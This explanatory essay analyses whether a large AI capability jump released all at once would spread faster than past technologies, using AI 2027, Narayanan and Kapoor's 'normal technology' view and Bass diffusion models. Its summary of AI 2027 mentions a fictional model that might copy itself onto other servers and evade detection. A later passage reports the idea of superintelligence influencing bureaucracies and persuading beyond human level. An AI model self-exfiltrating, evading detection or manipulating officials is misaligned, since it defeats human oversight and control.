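# Whether a large AI capability jump released all at once would spread faster than past technologies

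## What a diffusion lag is and how a single-step release could change it

Diffusion is the spread of a technology's actual use. A diffusion lag is the time from a stated starting point, such as invention or public release, to a stated level of use, such as half of all firms. A figure for the lag means little unless both points are given. New technologies usually reach most of their users long after they are invented. Electricity, for example, took more than 30 years to get from cities to farm households, according to Anthropic's *Economic Index* report on AI adoption (2025).

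An AI model's capability is what it can do when used well, whether or not anyone uses it that way. Deployment makes that capability available in a product or service, and diffusion is the adoption that may follow. A company releases gradually if it deploys each improvement soon after making it. It could instead hold back several generations of improvements and sell them together in one product, which would be a single-step release. Whether that product would spread faster than earlier technologies depends on what the diffusion lag consists of.

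### The scenario

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of such a build-up, in a month-by-month forecast written as a story about a fictional company, OpenBrain. In the story, OpenBrain's model in January 2027 is Agent-2, which triples the pace of the company's algorithmic progress (getting better AI out of the same computing power). The company keeps Agent-2 to itself because its safety team has found that the model might be able to copy itself onto other servers and evade detection, and because management wants it for research. By March, thousands of Agent-2 copies have helped produce Agent-3, which writes code better than the best human programmers. By June, the company makes about a year of algorithmic progress every month.

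The public gets none of this until July, when OpenBrain releases Agent-3-mini, which is less capable than Agent-3 but ten times cheaper. OpenBrain's customers never get an Agent-2 product.

Companies may hold models back to save resources as well as to avoid danger. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander (2025) expects them to release few models while AI is speeding up their research, because they would rather use the resources to speed it up further. This matters for diffusion, Alexander explains, because under gradual release, AIs that are 30% smarter arrive in a world that AIs 25% smarter have already changed. After a long private build-up, superintelligence (AI far better than people at every cognitive task) would arrive in a world that hasn't adapted to any of the AIs in between.

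The story is only partly a case of single-step release. OpenBrain releases its model in July because its rivals have just released models close to its own January coder, so the jump in what the public can use is smaller than the jump inside the company. The story's order of events is more useful than its dates, which are uncertain. Within months of publication, the forecasters had pushed their median back by a year and a half.

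In a single-step release, the new model is much stronger than the last one, and no intermediate models come out before it. A stronger model might spread faster under any release policy, so isolating the effect of the single step requires comparing it with a gradual release of the same gains, not with the slower spread of a weaker model.

### Four stages from method to effect

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a World Bank conference talk drawing on joint work with Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan divides the path from invention to social effect into four stages. The scheme adapts the sociologist Everett Rogers' theory of how innovations spread.

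| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers herding around the same ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Studies of how much a tool helps its users | The last mile to a working product; capability without reliability |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves; safety |
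| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

In an interview with the publisher Tim O'Reilly, Narayanan described the work that each stage involves. Product builders have to fit an unreliable technology into software that people expect to behave consistently. Early users then learn what the product is good for, where it fails and how to work around its failures. Adaptation takes longest because whole industries, and sometimes laws, have to change. In Narayanan's example, if AI could write large business programs from a prompt, vendors would have no reason to build one version and make thousands of clients adapt their work to it. Developers would instead generate software for each client, perhaps each team. Narayanan expects that change to take decades, largely regardless of how fast models improve.

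Electrifying factories also brought little advantage at first. The large gains came only once owners saw that they could send power to small, specialised machines around the plant.

A single-step release affects these stages differently. The methods stage happens in private before the release, so a lag measured from the release date leaves it out. The company has the most room to act in the products stage. It can spend the months of secrecy on packaging, meaning the interface, price, defaults and tuning that turn a capability into something people can use, and it can use its own unreleased models to help. Agent-3-mini's low price is an example of packaging. But Narayanan's talk describes a loop in which adoption provides the experience needed for further innovation, as with self-driving cars, and a company that releases nothing gets no such experience from outside users.

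A single-step release could speed up or slow down early adoption. People might learn one new tool instead of four in a row, and a very capable model might require less skill to use. But nobody would have practised on the versions in between. Adaptation is the stage least likely to speed up, since most of the work lies outside the model, in offices, regulatory agencies and legislatures.

### Deployment is not diffusion

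People who call AI adoption fast often mean deployment. A company can put a new model in front of hundreds of millions of users almost at once. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) accept that this is new but object to calling it diffusion. Measuring diffusion requires knowing how many people use the capability, for how long, and for what.

How widely a technology appears to have spread can depend heavily on which uses are counted. A survey by the American Medical Association found that most doctors use AI, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that this total includes transcribing dictated notes. About 12% of doctors reported asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

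A single-step release is, strictly, a deployment event. It changes what people *can* use on a given day.

### The parts of the lag

The four stages run from laboratory to society, but a finer division, based on what a prospective user has to wait for, is more useful for describing the lag itself. Access is the wait until the user can get the technology at an affordable price. Packaging is the wait until someone has made a usable product of it. User learning is the time it takes to find out what the product does well and form the habits to exploit it. Approval is the wait for permission from anyone who can block its use, such as a regulator, procurement office or security team. Reorganisation is the time a firm needs to adapt its workflows, jobs and sometimes its business model to the technology.

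Rogers' theory divides the adopter's side differently, into the stages of knowledge, persuasion, decision, implementation and confirmation. *The Deployment Wall* (2026), a paper on AI in large firms, summarises the theory as saying that most failures come during implementation and confirmation, not at the decision to adopt. In the terms used here, those failures occur mainly during learning and reorganisation, after the contract is signed.

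The mix varies a great deal by sector. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), coding assistants came into wide use among software developers within one to four years of release. Healthcare AI that matches human diagnostic accuracy in research settings often needs another three to five years, for regulatory approval, clinical integration and the training of physicians. That is approval, reorganisation and learning, in that order. (The two figures use different clocks, by the way. The coding figure starts at a product's release and the healthcare figure at a research result, so subtracting one from the other would be a mistake.)

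Cutting a month from one part of the lag cuts a month from the total only if the parts come one after another. When two parts run at the same time, the slower one determines when both are finished, so shortening the faster one saves no time. Project planners call the chain of steps that determines the finishing date the critical path.

With the early internet, the wait for access overlapped with the time people needed to learn the technology. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that people who bought a PC and a dial-up connection in the 1990s had often waited years for prices to fall, and had already gained some training by using the internet at work or at a friend's house. Most of the access delay is gone with AI, but Narayanan and Kapoor think this has made diffusion only slightly faster, because people still have to learn how to use it.

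Some invented numbers make the point exact. Suppose hospitals are to adopt a diagnostic model that runs in the cloud, so that access takes no time. Packaging takes 6 months. Approval then takes 36 months, and staff training, which takes 12, goes on alongside it. Reorganisation takes 18 months and cannot begin until approval and training are both complete. The lag is

6 + max(36, 12) + 18 = 60 months.

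A large improvement in one part of the lag can leave the total unchanged. If the model were so easy to use that training took 2 months, the lag would still be 60 months, because training was never on the critical path. Cutting approval to 24 months would reduce the lag to 48. But if approval fell below 12 months and training kept its original length, training would become the constraint, and further cuts to approval would not shorten the lag.

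### Where the clock starts

Suppose the same diagnostic capability exists in the laboratory at month 0. If the company releases it at once, wide use comes at month 60.

Suppose instead that the company holds the system until month 24. It finishes the packaging in the meantime and shows the system to the regulator early, so approval takes only 24 months from the release date. The lag from release is then 0 + 24 + 18 = 42 months, and wide use comes at month 66.

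| | Release at month 0 | Release at month 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Lag from release | 60 months | 42 months |
| Lag from first existence in the lab | 60 months | 66 months |
| Month of wide use | 60 | 66 |

Diffusion has sped up by nearly a third measured from release, but hospitals get the benefit six months later because the total time since the capability first existed has grown. Holding a capability back brings wide use forward only if it shortens the lag from release by more months than the hold lasts. Here, the company would have had to get that lag below 36 months.

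The example covers only one capability, but the scenario involves several generations. Suppose the last of the unreleased gains appeared in the lab at month 22. Under gradual release, with a new 60-month lag for each version, that gain would come into wide use at month 82. The single-step release brings both it and the month-0 gain into wide use at month 66, which is sixteen months sooner for the last gain but six months later for the first. A single-step release can therefore slow the spread of early improvements and speed up the spread of late ones.

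This comparison probably overstates the lag under gradual release, because it assumes that hospitals start from scratch with every version. A hospital that has trained its staff and redrawn its workflows for the month-0 model might adopt the month-22 model in weeks, though it could take longer if the regulator requires a new review of each version. The lag depends heavily on how much of the preparation for one version carries over to the next.

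Confusion about which date is being measured is also common in forecasts. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) distinguish three dates: when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it; when it is deployed in widely used products or workflows; and when it measurably affects productivity, labour markets or security. A computer scientist who predicts artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most economically valuable work as well as people) by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may therefore both be right. Sarma and colleagues add that AI may not have the long gaps between these dates that electrification had, partly because software can reach users almost instantly through the cloud.

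### A question that evidence can answer

To test whether a capability jump would spread faster, researchers need to specify a group of users, a level of use, and when the lag starts. The lag should start at release if the question is how much warning society gets after a launch, or when the capability exists in the lab if the question is whether secrecy delays the benefits. Researchers can then ask which parts of the lag would be shorter after a single-step release than after a gradual release of the same gains. Some parts might shrink a great deal and others not at all, so a single number for the whole lag could not settle the disagreement between Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect the slow parts to stay slow even if AI comes to improve itself, and *AI 2027*, which forecasts very rapid automation.

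The answer will also vary between adopters. In *AI 2027*, the US Department of Defense integrates OpenBrain's models slowly during 2026 because of bureaucracy and procurement rules, whereas new apps and business software flood the market as soon as Agent-3-mini appears. Part of the difference is what management researchers call absorptive capacity, an organisation's ability to recognise, assimilate and apply outside knowledge. *The Deployment Wall* also draws on a framework in which a worse technology in a ready organisation outperforms a better one in an unprepared organisation. Adopters whose tools, contracts, data and skills are in place before the release have already been through much of their lag, and an average over all firms would hide them.

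Some users skip most parts of the diffusion lag. Kapoor and Narayanan observed in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, in May 2026 that an attacker can do harm without going through the slow process of organisational adoption. An attacker needs access to the model and enough skill to use it, but no procurement office or retrained workforce, so most of the attacker's wait may come before the release.

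## The arguments for faster spread and for unchanged speed

The dispute over how fast a much stronger model would spread is mostly about which parts of the diffusion lag it could shorten. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, expects the slow parts to shrink or stop mattering. Narayanan and Kapoor expect them to stay slow, as they were for electricity and computers. Both sides argue mainly about strong models rather than how companies release them, so each argument might apply equally to a gradual release.

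### The drop-in worker

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the simplest argument for faster spread in *From GPT-4 to AGI* (2024), the opening chapter of *Situational Awareness*. Much of the chapter is about "unhobbling", his word for removing the limits that stop a model from using abilities it already has. The models of the time had no long-term memory, could barely use a computer and went wrong on long tasks. Aschenbrenner expected AI companies to fix these problems by about 2027 and produce a "drop-in remote worker", an agent that joins a firm, goes through onboarding like a new hire, messages its colleagues and finishes weeks-long projects alone.

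The argument about diffusion takes up a single paragraph of the chapter, and goes roughly like this:

1. Getting economic value out of the models that precede the drop-in worker takes a lot of tedious work ("schlep"), because firms have to change their workflows and build infrastructure around them.
2. The drop-in worker needs far less of this, since it can take over jobs that people already do remotely.
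3. AI companies may well build the drop-in worker before firms have finished fitting in its predecessors.
4. So the economic value of AI could jump when the drop-in worker arrives. Aschenbrenner compares this to a sonic boom.

Aschenbrenner qualifies the conclusion by calling the jump "somewhat discontinuous" and acknowledging that regulation or social choices could easily slow the rollout in medicine and law.

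If a drop-in worker really needs so little fitting, it will spread quickly whether or not the company released its predecessors. The weaker models could all be on sale, with firms yet to catch up with them. A single-step release would make the visible jump bigger, because outside firms would have earned nothing from models they never saw. But it wouldn't make the drop-in worker spread faster, and it might slow the spread if firms could have reused data connections and permissions set up for weaker models.

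The claim most open to doubt is that the drop-in worker needs little integration. Aschenbrenner notes that a smart new hire isn't much use five minutes after arriving but is quite useful a month later, after reading the company's documents and code. A model might read all of that in minutes, but the company would first have to give it access. A drop-in worker would therefore need little packaging and would take over much of the user's learning, but it would still have to wait for approval. That wait might be longer than for a chat window, since giving an agent accounts on every internal system is a bigger security decision.

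In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote to a machine-learning conference in July, Narayanan argues against the idea using the history of electricity. Electricity failed as a drop-in replacement for the steam engine, and factories needed about 40 years to reorganise around it. But the analogy supports a narrower conclusion than Narayanan draws. Replacing a steam engine with electric power gave the owner little that was new, whereas an AI worker that cost a small fraction of a salary would save money from the first month, even if the firm changed nothing else. Redesigning firms around AI might still take decades and bring the larger gains, but Aschenbrenner's argument for a jump depends only on the initial savings.

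Reliability is a more serious problem for the drop-in worker. An agent that scores 70% on a test may succeed every time on 70% of the tasks, and a firm can give it those tasks. Or it may fail unpredictably on any task 30% of the time, which makes it close to useless for unsupervised work. Narayanan's team measured this kind of consistency, as well as robustness to small changes, the agent's ability to judge its own success, and how much damage its failures do. Accuracy rose sharply across models that three leading companies released over about two years, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

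Narayanan reports that reliability is the concern people deploying AI cite most often. This finding also counts against Narayanan's own position, because reliability is a property of the AI system. A jump that included greater reliability would remove a large barrier that more accuracy alone leaves in place.

### The most aggressive adopters

Narayanan and Kapoor argued that safety concerns can hold AI back for decades, citing fields such as criminal justice and medicine, where most prediction still relies on old, simple statistical models. In its reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), the AI Futures Project argues that this evidence describes the most cautious adopters and an older kind of AI. A hospital that wanted a sepsis-prediction tool in the 2010s had to hold meetings, pay a vendor millions, hire IT experts and train its doctors. Now a doctor who wants a second opinion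 on a treatment plan types it into a chatbot, often without the hospital's involvement.

The argument for faster spread is that general AI is enough like a human assistant for people to fit it into their work with almost no preparation. They can therefore start using it without waiting for their institutions, and the most aggressive users set the pace. On this view, the uses that matter would spread fast even if many organisations lagged behind. The AI Futures Project also doesn't expect scandals to slow adoption much. In July 2025, the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" on the social network X after an untested update. X took it down briefly, and millions of people went on asking it for facts after it came back.

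The boldest adopters determine how soon a technology has an effect when one adopter's gain forces others to respond, as between rival armies, or when a few users can do a great deal of harm. When the effect is a total across many places, its speed depends on how quickly most of them adopt. National productivity depends on what most large employers do, and patients at a cautious hospital don't benefit from what a bolder hospital across town adopts.

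Using AI without permission also has limits. A doctor can paste a treatment plan into a chatbot, but can't give an agent the right to change the hospital's records. The more a model does by itself, the more it needs data and credentials that only the institution can provide. After a capability jump, much better advice might reach people within days through the chatbots they already use, while autonomous work would have to wait for the institution's approval.

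The AI Futures Project also claims, more narrowly, that three groups of adopters matter most: the AI labs, the government (especially politicians and their staff) and the military. It cites a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. It also cites $800 million in Defense Department contracts with four AI companies, which came more than a year earlier than in *AI 2027*. However, contracts show little about use. The AI Futures Project accepts that barriers are higher in industry, particularly where firms would have to build robots or refit factories.

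AI labs should be among the fastest adopters, since they face little regulation and their staff are very good at using AI. Even there, people needed time to adapt. Redwood Research's *My picture of the present in AI* (2026) estimates that AI tools sped up engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic by a factor of about 1.4 at the start of 2026 and about 1.6 some months later. The rise came partly from better models, and partly from better tooling, engineers learning to use the models, and changes to workflows. In any case, a lab adopts its own model before releasing it, so fast adoption inside the lab would speed up the private build-up but is little evidence of how quickly anyone else would adopt the product.

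### Could AI remove its own obstacles?

Both Aschenbrenner and the AI Futures Project expect advanced AI to help remove the remaining obstacles to its use. Aschenbrenner imagines automated engineers solving the remaining bottlenecks to automating everything. The AI Futures Project suggests that labs could use superintelligence to influence bureaucracies into cutting red tape. The reasoning is that a superintelligent system solves problems better than people do, including the problems that slow adoption, so these obstacles will fall faster than they ever have before. History is a poor guide here because earlier technologies, such as electricity, could not help remove the obstacles to their own adoption.

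Some obstacles are tasks, such as writing integration code or filling in procurement forms, which better models should speed up. Others consist mostly of waiting. Narayanan's example is the clinical trial, which often requires thousands of people and 10 to 15 years.

The AI Futures Project replied to a similar point about self-driving cars, which took two decades of road testing. It argued that some teenagers drive passably after ten or twenty hours at the wheel, so the long feedback loop may only show how inefficiently current AI learns from data. That is a good answer about how long an AI needs to learn a skill, but a much worse one about how long a regulator needs to find out whether a drug harms people after five years.

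Other obstacles persist because the people in charge won't or can't change. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, give the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the enormous cost of not modernising it is apparent. To remove these obstacles, an AI would have to change minds, and the two camps disagree about how well it could. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The AI Futures Project sees no reason why AI's persuasive ability should stop at the human level.

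If AI can remove obstacles to its own adoption, that might explain why adoption would accelerate once it was under way, but it doesn't explain how adoption would start. In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish an AI system's capability, meaning the tasks it can solve, from its power to change its environment, which depends on the access people give it. An AI that is negotiating with regulators on a company's behalf already has a good deal of access.

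### Barriers outside the model

The argument for unchanged speed is that the slow stages of diffusion, such as training workers, reorganising firms and changing laws, happen outside the model. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore conclude that a model can't speed them up by improving its own design.

Those who argue that AI spreads no faster than past technologies consider the near-instant deployment of chatbots only a small gain in speed. They give little weight to the well-known chart showing that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, because two months is too short for people to rework their jobs around a new tool. If they're right, a single-step release would mostly speed up deployment, which is already nearly instant.

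The argument for unchanged speed is weakest where it infers that barriers outside the model are unaffected by the model. A firm that won't reorganise to save 5% of its costs might do so to save 50%. A regulator might review a treatment sooner if patients were demanding it. In both cases the barrier is outside the model, but people lower it because they would now lose more by waiting. Narayanan and Kapoor allow for this. They write that many of the limits on AI are external and *should be*, and they describe their view as much as a prescription as a prediction. Unchanged speed is then partly a choice, and societies could choose differently under competitive pressure.

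Releasing a large capability jump all at once could itself affect how fast it spreads. With gradual release, the disadvantage of waiting grows in steps that may each be too small to justify a reorganisation or an emergency rule, whereas a large jump increases it all at once. A sudden jump would also make the risks seem greater, so it is hard to say whether institutions would hurry or become more cautious.

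### Speeding up the wrong step

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that AI often speeds up steps that weren't the bottleneck. Earlier technologies had already made those steps faster, and regulation or other outside constraints tend to slow the remaining ones. In *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* (2026), they apply this argument to software work, which they divide into deciding what to build, executing it, and delivering something that the team can answer for. Coding agents mainly speed up the execution. Their best evidence is a study of 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. With AI agents, developers wrote about eight times as many lines of code but put out only 30% more releases.

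A simple formula shows how the two figures fit together. Let *s* be the share of working time that execution took before AI, and suppose that AI makes execution *k* times faster while everything else takes as long as before. Output then grows by a factor of

1 / (1 − *s* + *s*/*k*).

With *k* = 8 and a factor of 1.3, *s* is about 0.26, close to the one-third that Narayanan suggested in the keynote. If execution went from eight times faster to instant, the factor would rise only to 1 / (1 − 0.26), or about 1.36, adding less than 5% to the number of releases. This fits Kapoor and Narayanan's prediction that instant and perfect execution would change little. The calculation is rough because eight times as much code doesn't mean eight times the speed, and releases vary in size.

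The prediction depends on how much time teams spend on deciding and delivering. By the same formula, if a stronger model also halved that time, output would grow by a factor of about 2.7. Kapoor and Narayanan give two reasons to doubt that the time would halve. Once AI can make a given decision, that decision stops being a source of competitive advantage, and people shift their effort to other decisions. And as long as people are accountable for software, they have to spend time understanding it.

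The accountability argument rests partly on today's AI being unreliable. Kapoor and Narayanan say that if this changes, people can still choose to keep humans accountable through norms, law and policy. A drop-in worker, however, would by definition decide and deliver as well as execute. The GitHub figures come from agents that mostly handled execution, so they are good evidence against expecting much from faster coding but weak evidence about a system that can do the whole job.

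### The exception for self-improvement

In a footnote to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement (AI building better AI, which builds better AI in turn). Their earlier *AGI is not a milestone* allowed that self-improvement might have some sudden effects, even if wide diffusion took longer. In July 2026, Narayanan again said that their framework holds unless and until there is a discontinuity of this kind.

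Narayanan and Kapoor's framework is awkward to apply to single-step release because the scenario starts with a company using AI to speed up its own AI research, which is the area where they trust the framework least.

The significance of the concession depends on the kind of self-improvement. Narayanan says the term could cover anything from automated adjustment of a model's settings to replacing the creativity of the entire worldwide research community. He expects the near-term version to improve qualities that a computer can check, such as speed and efficiency, much more than creativity. In that case, months of private progress might produce a model that was far cheaper and faster but not much more dependable. Such a model would shorten the wait for affordable access but would not change most of the lag.

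### What the two camps agree on

In November 2025 Kapoor and Narayanan published a joint statement with Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They describe "strong AGI" as "humans in the cloud", meaning systems that learn, adapt, work autonomously and coordinate at least as well as top humans, but faster and more cheaply. They agree that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI arrives, with industries handing over tasks slowly as they become convinced that AI is reliable and build the interfaces and workflows it needs. They also agree that if strong AGI is developed and deployed within the next decade, things will not be normal at all.

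The agreement on gradual diffusion seems to conflict with the AI Futures Project's claim, a few months earlier, that AI appeared to be the fastest-spreading technology ever. Both can be true only if casual use spreads quickly while people hand over whole tasks to AI slowly.

The statement considerably narrows the dispute over single-step release. Both camps should expect a withheld system to spread gradually if it is weaker than strong AGI and to break with the past if it is strong AGI, though the *AI 2027* forecasters add that the break might come somewhat before strong AGI. The expectation about strong AGI is partly a matter of definition, since a system that adapts to new situations as well as the best people do would need little help fitting into an office.

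The remaining disagreement is whether a company could build strong AGI in private. Kapoor and Narayanan think it could not, because they see strong AGI as a joint property of the system and its environment. In their view, building it requires a feedback loop with the real world, which a company largely gives up if it releases nothing. *AI 2027* argues that automated research could produce strong AGI inside the lab. Both sides believe that rapid gains in secret would be dangerous, because secrecy hinders oversight and coordination.

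### Predictions on which they differ

In the joint statement, both camps thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028 AI would match or beat expert humans on nearly all existing tests, perhaps including the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3. They disagree about what such scores mean for real work, so benchmark scores won't settle which camp is right.

| What to watch | Narayanan and Kapoor | *AI 2027* forecasters |
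|---|---|---|
| Baffling failures at simple tasks, such as booking a flight | Likely to last much longer than ten years | Plausibly fixed within five years, probably within ten |
| Jobs that people do better than the best AI | Many, for at least 50 years | Very few after strong AGI, with median forecasts of 2030, 2033 and 2035 |
| Predicting elections and other geopolitical events | No meaningful advantage over trained teams of people | Probably some room to improve on the best people |

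The medians date from November 2025. FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting company that worked on the *AI 2027* timelines, reports that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts lengthened during 2025, then shortened early in 2026. They shortened slightly more in August, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

That update also tracks a milestone closer to everyday business, the "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Reaching it wouldn't refute Kapoor and Narayanan, because a company that would choose the AI over its engineers might still employ both if it didn't have to choose. A better test is the gap between growth in code and growth in releases. Kapoor and Narayanan expect it to persist as models improve, whereas a true drop-in worker should close much of it.

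Narayanan may also have promised to change his view significantly if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. A commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* recalls him saying so in an interview. An assistant that worked for one person without any setup would support Aschenbrenner's claim about easy integration, though a firm would still have to decide what to give it access to.

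## Mathematical models of how successive product generations spread

Since the 1960s, marketing researchers have fitted equations to the spread of new products, including successive generations of a product, such as memory chips. The equations separate how many users a product wins from how quickly it wins them, since a better product can win more users without winning them any sooner.

### The Bass model

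The standard equation comes from Frank Bass (1969), in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables*. Bass assumed that the chance of someone buying a product for the first time depends on how many people have already bought it. The model has three parameters:

- *m* is the market size, the number of people who will eventually adopt.
- *p* is the rate of independent adoption, meaning the rate at which people who haven't yet adopted do so regardless of what others do.
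- *q* is the rate of imitation, which sets how strongly existing adopters draw in the rest.

Let *F*(*t*) be the share of the market that has adopted by time *t*. The people who remain adopt at a rate of *p* + *qF*(*t*), so nearly all adoption is independent at first and imitation takes over as *F* grows. Solving the equation gives an S-shaped curve:

*F*(*t*) = (1 − e^(−(*p*+*q*)*t*)) / (1 + (*q*/*p*)e^(−(*p*+*q*)*t*))

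The number of adopters is *m* times *F*(*t*). Setting *F* to one half gives the half-way time, ln(2 + *q*/*p*) / (*p* + *q*), which doesn't depend on *m*.

Typical values are *p* = 0.03 and *q* = 0.38 a year, the averages over 213 applications of the model. *Extent and Impact of Incubation Time in New Product Diffusion* (Kohli, Lehmann and Pae, 1999) quotes these averages from earlier work. With these values, half the market adopts in about 6.6 years.

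Suppose a company releases a much better AI model into a market of 100 million people. The effect on the speed of adoption depends on which parameter the jump in quality changes.

| What the jump changes | Time to half the market | Time to 50 million users |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.6 years | 6.6 years |
| *m* doubles to 200 million | 6.6 years | 4.2 years |
| *p* rises to 0.10 | 3.7 years | 3.7 years |
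| *q* doubles to 0.76 | 4.2 years | 4.2 years |

If the better model is simply useful to more people, *m* doubles. Twice as many people have adopted it by any given date, but the half-way time stays the same. The product still reaches 50 million users more than two years sooner, so a record such as ChatGPT's 100 million users in two months could come from a bigger market, a faster spread or both.

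Adopters who prepared before the release could raise *p*, but a *p* of 0.10 means that people keep adopting independently at that rate every year, whereas prepared adopters would tend to adopt soon after launch. It may be more realistic to leave *p* at 0.03 and let some of the market adopt on the first day. About 14% of the market would have to do so to cut the half-way time to 3.7 years.

It's less clear why a single-step release would raise *q*. Imitation requires existing users to imitate, and on launch day nobody outside the company has used the product. A very impressive model might get people talking more once it was out, but the same model might also do that at the end of a gradual release.

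### Two generations at once

The Bass model follows one product until everyone who wants it has it. Norton and Bass (1987), in *A Diffusion Theory Model of Adoption and Substitution for Successive Generations*, added a second product that takes users from the first. If the second generation comes out τ years after the first, the numbers using each are:

*S*₁(*t*) = *m*₁*F*(*t*) × [1 − *F*(*t* − τ)]

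*S*₂(*t*) = *F*(*t* − τ) × [*m*₂ + *m*₁*F*(*t*)]

Here *m*₁ is the market for the first generation, and *m*₂ is the extra market that only the second can reach. Before the second product launches, *F*(*t* − τ) is zero and the first follows an ordinary Bass curve. After that, the first product's users gradually switch to the second, which also attracts people who never wanted the first.

Norton and Bass applied the model to shipments of semiconductors, including successive generations of DRAM, the chips that computers use as working memory. They estimated the parameters from part of the data and forecast later shipments. Muller and Peres (2022) report in *Innovation Diffusion*, a history of the field, that the model performed best when *p* and *q* were the same for every generation and only the market grew. In other words, better chips sold in larger numbers, but each generation spread through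 its market at the same pace.

This is some of the best evidence for unchanged speed, though it comes from a very orderly market. Chip buyers were mostly electronics manufacturers that bought chips continually for their own products and could plan for each increase in capacity, so the result describes gradual release. The model also assumes, as Muller and Peres point out, that sales are proportional to the number of people who have adopted so far. It therefore suits products that customers keep paying for, not durable goods. AI subscriptions fit that assumption fairly well.

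### A withheld generation in the equations

*The dynamics of innovation diffusion* (Langrené, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of Bass-type models, includes the three-generation version of these equations. Three generations are enough to compare a gradual release with a single-step release of the same gains.

Take an AI model with a market of 100 million people and two later improvements that would each add 50 million. Under gradual release, the company launches the improvements in years 2 and 4. Under single-step release, it withholds the year-2 version and launches both improvements together in year 4. With *p* = 0.03 and *q* = 0.38 throughout, the totals at year 8 are:

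| | Gradual release | Single-step release |
|---|---|---|
| Users of the newest version | 23 million | 39 million |
| Users of any version | 99 million | 88 million |

With the single-step release, more people use the newest version but fewer use the technology overall, because the people the year-2 version would have attracted start two years later. If *p* and *q* are the same for every launch, both differences hold at any date after year 4, whatever the market sizes.

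I would not lean on the first row, however.

In the equations, users of the first version can reach the third only through the second, so the delay caused by an intermediate version is built into the model. Real customers could go straight from the first to the third, and a chatbot company can switch its existing users to a new model overnight. The result in the second row is more robust because it depends only on the assumption that some people would have found the intermediate version good enough to adopt as their first.

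### Leapfrogging

Skipping a product generation is called leapfrogging. The Norton-Bass equations give one total for everyone who moves from the first product's market to the second product, without separating people who had the first product from leapfroggers, who never bought it.

In 1996, Mahajan and Muller distinguished upgrading from leapfrogging by modeling owners and non-owners of a durable product as separate groups. An owner who buys the new generation is upgrading, and a potential buyer of the old generation who buys the new one instead is leapfrogging. Mahajan and Muller applied the model to four generations of IBM mainframe computers, from vacuum tubes to silicon chips.

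Jiang and Jain (2012), in *A Generalized Norton–Bass Model for Multigeneration Diffusion*, made the same separation using only the parameters that Norton and Bass already had. Write *f* for the rate at which *F* grows. At time *t*, the second generation gains users from the first generation's market in two ways:

- Leapfrogging adds *m*₁*f*(*t*)*F*(*t* − τ) a year. These people would have bought the first generation now, but buy the second instead.
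- Upgrading adds *m*₁*F*(*t*)*f*(*t* − τ) a year. These people already use the first generation and replace it.

The balance depends heavily on when the second generation arrives. With the typical *p* and *q*, about 42% of the first generation's market leapfrogs if the second arrives after one year, 35% after two, and 17% after five. The size of the improvement affects these shares only if it changes *p* or *q*.

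Some people leapfrog because they are waiting for a better version, and others because the old product never appealed to them. Chandrasekaran, Tellis and James (2018), in *Customer Segmentation, Leapfrogging, Switching, and Cannibalization*, call them "doubtful" and "bold" leapfroggers. Their model also lets people abandon the old technology at a different rate than they adopt the new one, since many households have kept a landline alongside a mobile phone. They fitted it to seven pairs of technologies in up to 105 countries, for a total of 441 pair-country combinations. Early in a new technology's life, leapfroggers made up a significantly larger share of its adopters in developing countries than in developed ones.

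So experience with the previous technology is often unnecessary. But the leapfroggers in these data could benefit from the repair shops, trained staff and advice left behind by people who had used the technology they skipped. After a single-step release, nobody has used the intermediate versions, so there are no such users to learn from.

### Does each generation spread faster than the last?

A review by Peres, Muller and Mahajan (2010) found that several later studies agreed with Norton and Bass that *p* and *q* stay constant from one generation to the next. But new products in general have spread faster over the decades. Christophe Van den Bulte, whose work the review covers, studied 31 categories of consumer electronics and household products and estimated that their spread accelerated by about 2% a year on average between 1946 and 1980, nearly doubling in speed over the whole period.

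Stremersch, Muller and Peres (2010) suggested that the speed-up comes before takeoff, the point at which sales first rise sharply. This could explain why products in general sped up while successive generations of the same product did not. The Bass model largely ignores the period before takeoff, so two products can have the same *p* and *q* even if one took years longer to take off. The omission matters because, in another study that the review describes, product categories introduced after the Second World War took six years on average to reach takeoff. Across all the categories in that study, only 1.7% of the potential market had bought by takeoff.

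Stremersch and colleagues used data on 12 product categories to estimate how a product's generation and launch year affected its chance of takeoff in a given year. Later generations took off sooner, but generation had no effect once they accounted for launch year.

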